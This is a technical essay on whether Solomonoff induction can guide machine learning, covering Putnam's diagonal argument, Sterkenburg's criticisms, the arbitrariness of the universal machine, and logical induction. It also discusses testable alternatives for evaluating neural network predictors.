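Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, so a developer can't compare a model with it as they could with a forecaster that always states the base rate. A developer who hears that the predictor is ideal may reasonably ask what to do differently. The dispute over whether the theory has an answer began slightly before the theory itself, in 1963, when Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which Putnam took to be a search for a universal formal method of learning from experience. Putnam wanted such a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, but no method can do both.

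### Putnam's diagonal argument

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by computing the predictor's forecast and then choosing a bit to which it assigns a probability of at most 50%. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor loses at least one bit per symbol on this sequence, no better than a coin toss, while a program that generates the sequence loses nothing, so the predictor's regret grows without limit.

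For example, suppose a predictor treats the whole sequence as one segment and uses partition tree weighting's rule for a segment, which sets the probability that the next symbol is 1 to (number of 1s + ½)/(number of symbols + 1). If we choose 0 whenever the forecast is exactly 50%, the construction produces 010101 and so on, which is an easy pattern to predict.

For a larger predictor, the sequence may be much harder to recognise, because the program that generates it has to contain the predictor. For a language model with 70 billion weights, that program could be more than a trillion bits long, and even Solomonoff's predictor might do no better than chance for the first trillion symbols. Putnam's argument proves that no network is universal, but it gives little reason to expect a large network to fail on sequences that occur in practice.

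The argument implies that a predictor that learns every sequence with a program shorter than *n* bits must itself take at least about *n* bits to describe. Otherwise, its own diagonal sequence would be among those it has to learn.

### Why weaker kinds of computability do not help

A mixture over all computable predictors has bounded regret against each of them, so it succeeds whenever any of them does, but by Putnam's argument the mixture itself is not computable. Solomonoff's theory, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, uses a larger pool that adds distributions a computer can only approximate from below, including some whose probabilities add up to less than one. This pool contains a universal prior, *M*. For each other member of the pool, *M* gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that member gives it.

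The probabilities of whole sequences can be approximated from below, but the forecasts, which are ratios of those probabilities, cannot. Approximation from below therefore doesn't escape the diagonal argument, though it seems to.

To see why, suppose a computer could approximate the forecasts from below too. As soon as the running estimate for a 1 passed 50%, we would know that the true forecast was above 50%. So we write 1s until the estimate passes 50%. It must do so eventually, because a sequence of only 1s is computable and the predictor learns all computable sequences. Then we write a 0 and repeat the process. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and before each 0 the predictor gave a 1 a probability above 50%. The predictor therefore never learns this sequence, which is a contradiction.

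The forecasts are limit-computable, so we could weaken the requirement again and accept every limit-computable predictor as a possible method. But Putnam's original argument would then apply to these predictors, since each one fails on some limit-computable sequence. Sterkenburg notes that the same happens at every further level of uncomputability.

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable pattern, but the diagonal argument shows that no computable method can do this. Sterkenburg adds that if we drop the requirement of computability, a plain mixture over computable sources would be simpler and easier to interpret than Solomonoff's predictor.

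### The case for a gold standard

Solomonoff thought the theory was useful despite being incomputable. In a 1997 passage that Sterkenburg quotes, he wrote that "algorithmic probability can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". The abstract of a 2009 work, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* on Solomonoff's website, makes the stronger claim that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction".

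Sterkenburg compares this position to ideal epistemology, the study of norms of rationality that no limited reasoner can satisfy but people can try to approximate. For example, nobody's beliefs are fully consistent, but someone who notices a contradiction still has a reason to change their mind. The comparison also shows that an ideal is useful only if people can tell when they fall short of it. They can often find and remove an inconsistency, but nobody can compute how far a forecast is from Solomonoff's.

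*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* concludes that algorithmic probability and Kolmogorov complexity have become a "theoretical compass" for understanding and scaling up learning machines. It also says that the gap between networks and Solomonoff induction is still large and will never be zero. To describe the gap, it splits a network's expected loss into three parts. If μ is the true source of the data *x* and π is the network, then

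$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log\frac{1}{\pi(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log\frac{1}{\mu(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log\frac{M(x)}{\pi(x)}\right]$$

The first term on the right is loss that no predictor can avoid. The second is the ideal's regret, which is at most about the complexity of the source. The third is how much worse the network does than the ideal.

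The third term would show a developer how much a better network could gain, but only the total on the left is measurable. The third term can also be negative. If describing the source takes 100 bits, a predictor built for that source may lose up to 100 bits less than *M*, so moving closer to *M* can make a network worse at its task. The review writes the third term as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, but that is correct only if the data come from *M* itself.

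Solomonoff induction has at least led to new experiments, such as training neural networks on the outputs of random programs. It is less clear whether it can help developers choose between two networks.

### Why almost anything counts as an approximation

Sterkenburg separates the claim that machine learning is approaching Solomonoff's ideal from the claim that it should. The problem with the first claim is that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of that ideal for some choice of universal machine and limits.

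A universal machine can be built around any predictor, however bad. If a program starts with a 1, the machine samples from the predictor's distribution. If it starts with a 0, the machine counts to a quadrillion and then runs the rest of the program as an ordinary universal machine would. The delay does not change what any program prints, so the machine is still universal and its prior has all of Solomonoff's guarantees. But an approximation that stops every program after a quadrillion steps cuts off all the programs that start with a 0. If the bad predictor runs faster than that, it is the only thing left in the mixture.

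A predictor that always assigns a probability of 50% passes this test, and so does one that always predicts that the current pattern will break. The claim that a network approximates Solomonoff's predictor, for some machine and some limits, therefore rules nothing out.

On the second claim, Sterkenburg argues that the theory justifies its ideal by universal reliability. Every version of the ideal has this property, whichever machine defines it, and no computable approximation does, so the justification gives no reason to prefer one approximation to another. Sterkenburg finds little left beyond advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" Supporters would add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight, but this advice is also empty until somebody chooses a code, because every predictor favours the sequences that are short in some code.

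Sterkenburg is right about universality, but developers can get more useful advice from the regret bound for Bayesian mixtures. If the hypotheses have equal weight, a pool a thousand times larger raises the bound by only about 10 bits, so a developer with enough computing power should usually accept the larger pool. But the bound holds for any Bayesian mixture, so this advice doesn't depend on including every computable hypothesis.

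### Choosing a machine, and Neth's dilemma

The choice of machine is arbitrary, and its effects do not always wear off. Suppose that on one machine a program that prints 0s forever takes 20 bits, while a program that prints a thousand 0s and then only 1s takes 40 bits. On another machine the second program is a built-in instruction, and the lengths are reversed. Counting only these two programs, after a thousand 0s the first machine's predictor gives odds of about a million to one that the next symbol is 0, while the second machine's predictor gives the same odds that it is 1.

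If the next symbol is a 0, the second predictor loses about 20 bits and abandons the wrong program. More generally, on data from a computable source, every Solomonoff predictor converges to the true probabilities with probability one, so the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. But this holds only if we fix the machines before the data grow. Sterkenburg points out that if the sequence comes first, the difference between two machines can be arbitrarily large. For example, one could store any particular file in a machine and have a one-bit program print it.

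Sterkenburg also reports a dilemma from 2023, in which Neth argued that supporters of Solomonoff induction can't combine their standard replies to two objections. They answer the objection that the predictor is uncomputable by recommending a computable approximation, and the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that all the predictors converge. The replies conflict because the approximations need not converge to one another.

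For example, the forecasts of the frequency rule from Putnam's argument converge to 50% on the alternating sequence 010101... Suppose the rule is mixed with a second predictor that expects alternation and has a starting weight of one in a million. After about 20 symbols the mixture begins to favour alternation, and it soon becomes nearly certain of each new symbol. The frequency rule and the mixture each count as an approximation for some machine, yet more data will never make their forecasts on this sequence agree.

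This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a prior without assumptions, but less so for a developer, who already has to choose an architecture and a training set and does not expect the effects of those choices to disappear. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* recommends training on varied text, code and mathematics, but this still amounts to choosing a machine, because it favours some programs over others. Grau-Moya and colleagues' theorem holds for almost any such choice, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to add more code or more novels.

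### Fixing the machine before the test

Sterkenburg applies the same criticism to Mingard and colleagues' finding that networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting and may be important, but objects to treating a Lempel-Ziv measure as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and the network's bias as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior. On Sterkenburg's reading, the experiment found that certain networks have a bias resembling that of one popular family of compressors. The next question is which kinds of data suit this bias, and we cannot answer it with Solomonoff's theorems.

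The best answer to this criticism is to choose the machine, the program lengths, the running time and the measure of complexity before looking at any results. The trick with the slow machine works only because someone chose the machine to suit the predictor. In their experiment with random programs, Grau-Moya and colleagues instead set a programming language and a limit of 1,000 steps. With such limits, the approximation makes definite forecasts that a network may fail to match.

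A bounded mixture with Solomonoff's weights loses at most 40 bits on any sequence that a 40-bit program generates within the mixture's limits. A network that loses 90 bits on such a sequence is therefore not close to the mixture on that sequence.

Someone who picks the machine afterwards can still make a fair comparison by adding a penalty for the choice to the loss. The regret bound determines the size of the penalty. Picking one machine from a list of a thousand fixed in advance adds about 10 bits, while building one around a large language model could add more than a trillion bits.

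As Sterkenburg acknowledges, Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity. This also partly defends them, because it suggests that they did not have to search for a measure that fitted.

But if we fix everything in advance, we concede Sterkenburg's main point. A prior with limits is not universal, so if it predicts a network's behaviour well, the reason must be that its particular bias matches both the network and the data. Solomonoff's theory was still useful as a guide to which bias to look for.

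### A diagonal argument against logical inductors

Putnam's argument also applies to logical induction, even though a computer can run logical induction in principle. To construct a diagonal sequence, let sentence *n* be true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents. A computer can settle every one of these sentences by running the algorithm and reading off the price, so their truth values form a computable sequence. The price is below 50 cents whenever the sentence is true and at least 50 cents whenever it is false, so the reasoner never does better than a coin toss.

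An opponent with more computing time than the reasoner could run the reasoner's algorithm first and know every answer it will give. This doesn't violate the logical induction criterion, because Garrabrant and colleagues require the reasoner to withstand only efficient traders, and it can use far more computation than they do.

The same approach works for predicting data. A mixture of all the programs that forecast symbol *n* within $n^2$ steps is computable, provided the mixture may take more steps than that. Its regret against each of those programs is bounded, so they also predict poorly on the diagonal sequence constructed to make the mixture fail. A real machine can therefore be universal for a class of predictors that use fewer resources than it does.

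A logical inductor's limiting prices can predict data as well as Solomonoff's *M* does, up to a constant, so by Putnam's argument they can't be computable. Garrabrant and colleagues note that these prices are only limit-computable. A logical inductor therefore becomes fully universal only in the limit, which no machine reaches.

### Finite evidence cannot refute the criterion

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* calls the logical induction criterion "gratifyingly strong", but the criterion imposes no constraint over any finite period.

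Suppose a model gives absurd probabilities to finitely many sentences on each of the first 1,000 days. Some computable sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a sequence still satisfies the criterion if its prices are changed on finitely many days. So if we replace its first 1,000 days of prices with the model's probabilities, the new sequence is also a logical inductor.

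If the model with altered early prices were not a logical inductor, some efficient trader would exploit it. We could then build a second trader to use against the original prices, which does nothing for 1,000 days and then makes the same trades as the first. Whenever the first trader would look up an early price, the second uses a stored copy of the model's record. The record is finite, so storing it adds only a fixed amount of computation, and the second trader is still efficient.

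The two traders' holdings differ only by the trades the first one made in the first 1,000 days. Those trades are worth a limited amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Since the first trader has limited possible losses and unlimited possible gains, so does the second. The second trader therefore exploits the original prices, which is impossible because those prices satisfy the criterion.

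Every finite record of beliefs is the beginning of some logical inductor, so a finite record can't show that a system fails the criterion. It can't show that a system meets the criterion either, because even a perfect record could be followed by prices that a trader can exploit, such as "1 + 1 = 2" priced at 50 cents every day from then on.

When a model gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 110%, this is evidence that its current answers are incoherent, but it isn't evidence about what the model's beliefs would become if it could reason forever. Adding a deadline to the logical induction criterion doesn't solve this problem in general, because no computable deadline works for every provable sentence.

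Examining how a system works can sometimes show that it fails the logical induction criterion. If a language model has fixed weights, always spends the same amount of computation on a question and always gives the same probability when asked again, its limiting probability for each sentence is its first answer. A logical inductor over arithmetic gives a sentence a limiting probability of exactly 1 if and only if the sentence is provable. If the model were a logical inductor, we could find out whether any given sentence was provable by checking whether the model gave it probability 1, and no algorithm can do that. So no such model is a logical inductor, however good its answers are. The argument does not cover a system that spends more and more computation on each question over time.

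The weakness of Solomonoff's theory is that no computable predictor meets its regret bound against every computable rival. The bound does hold after every symbol, so a finite sequence can show that a predictor fails to meet it.

### What makes an ideal testable

An ideal can guide a real machine once someone states how much computation the machine and its competitors may use, what should be true after a given amount of data, and which other theory makes a different prediction.

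Genewein and colleagues' experiment on coins with changing biases met all three conditions, partly because the ideal was a small mixture that an efficient algorithm could compute. The rival was a different assumption about when the bias can change.

For uncertainty about mathematics, defensive forecasting guarantees a limit on error after a finite number of questions. With 10 tests and 10,000 questions, the average error on a test that covers every question is at most about 3 percentage points. A record of 10,000 questions can therefore show that a forecaster has missed this limit, whereas no finite record can show a violation of the logical induction criterion. One could check a language model's stated probabilities against the same limit.

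A similar test could distinguish whether a network is biased towards short programs or only towards repetition. A program of a few hundred bits can print 10,000 bits that a Lempel-Ziv compressor cannot shorten. If the machine is fixed in advance, Solomonoff's predictor would lose at most a few hundred bits on that output, while a predictor that only detects repetition would lose about 10,000. The program would have to be fast enough for the network to imitate, since otherwise the network might fail only because it lacks computation.

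Shaw and colleagues' experiment with odd and even numbers of 1s came close to such a test because a transformer could run the short program but ordinary training failed to find it.
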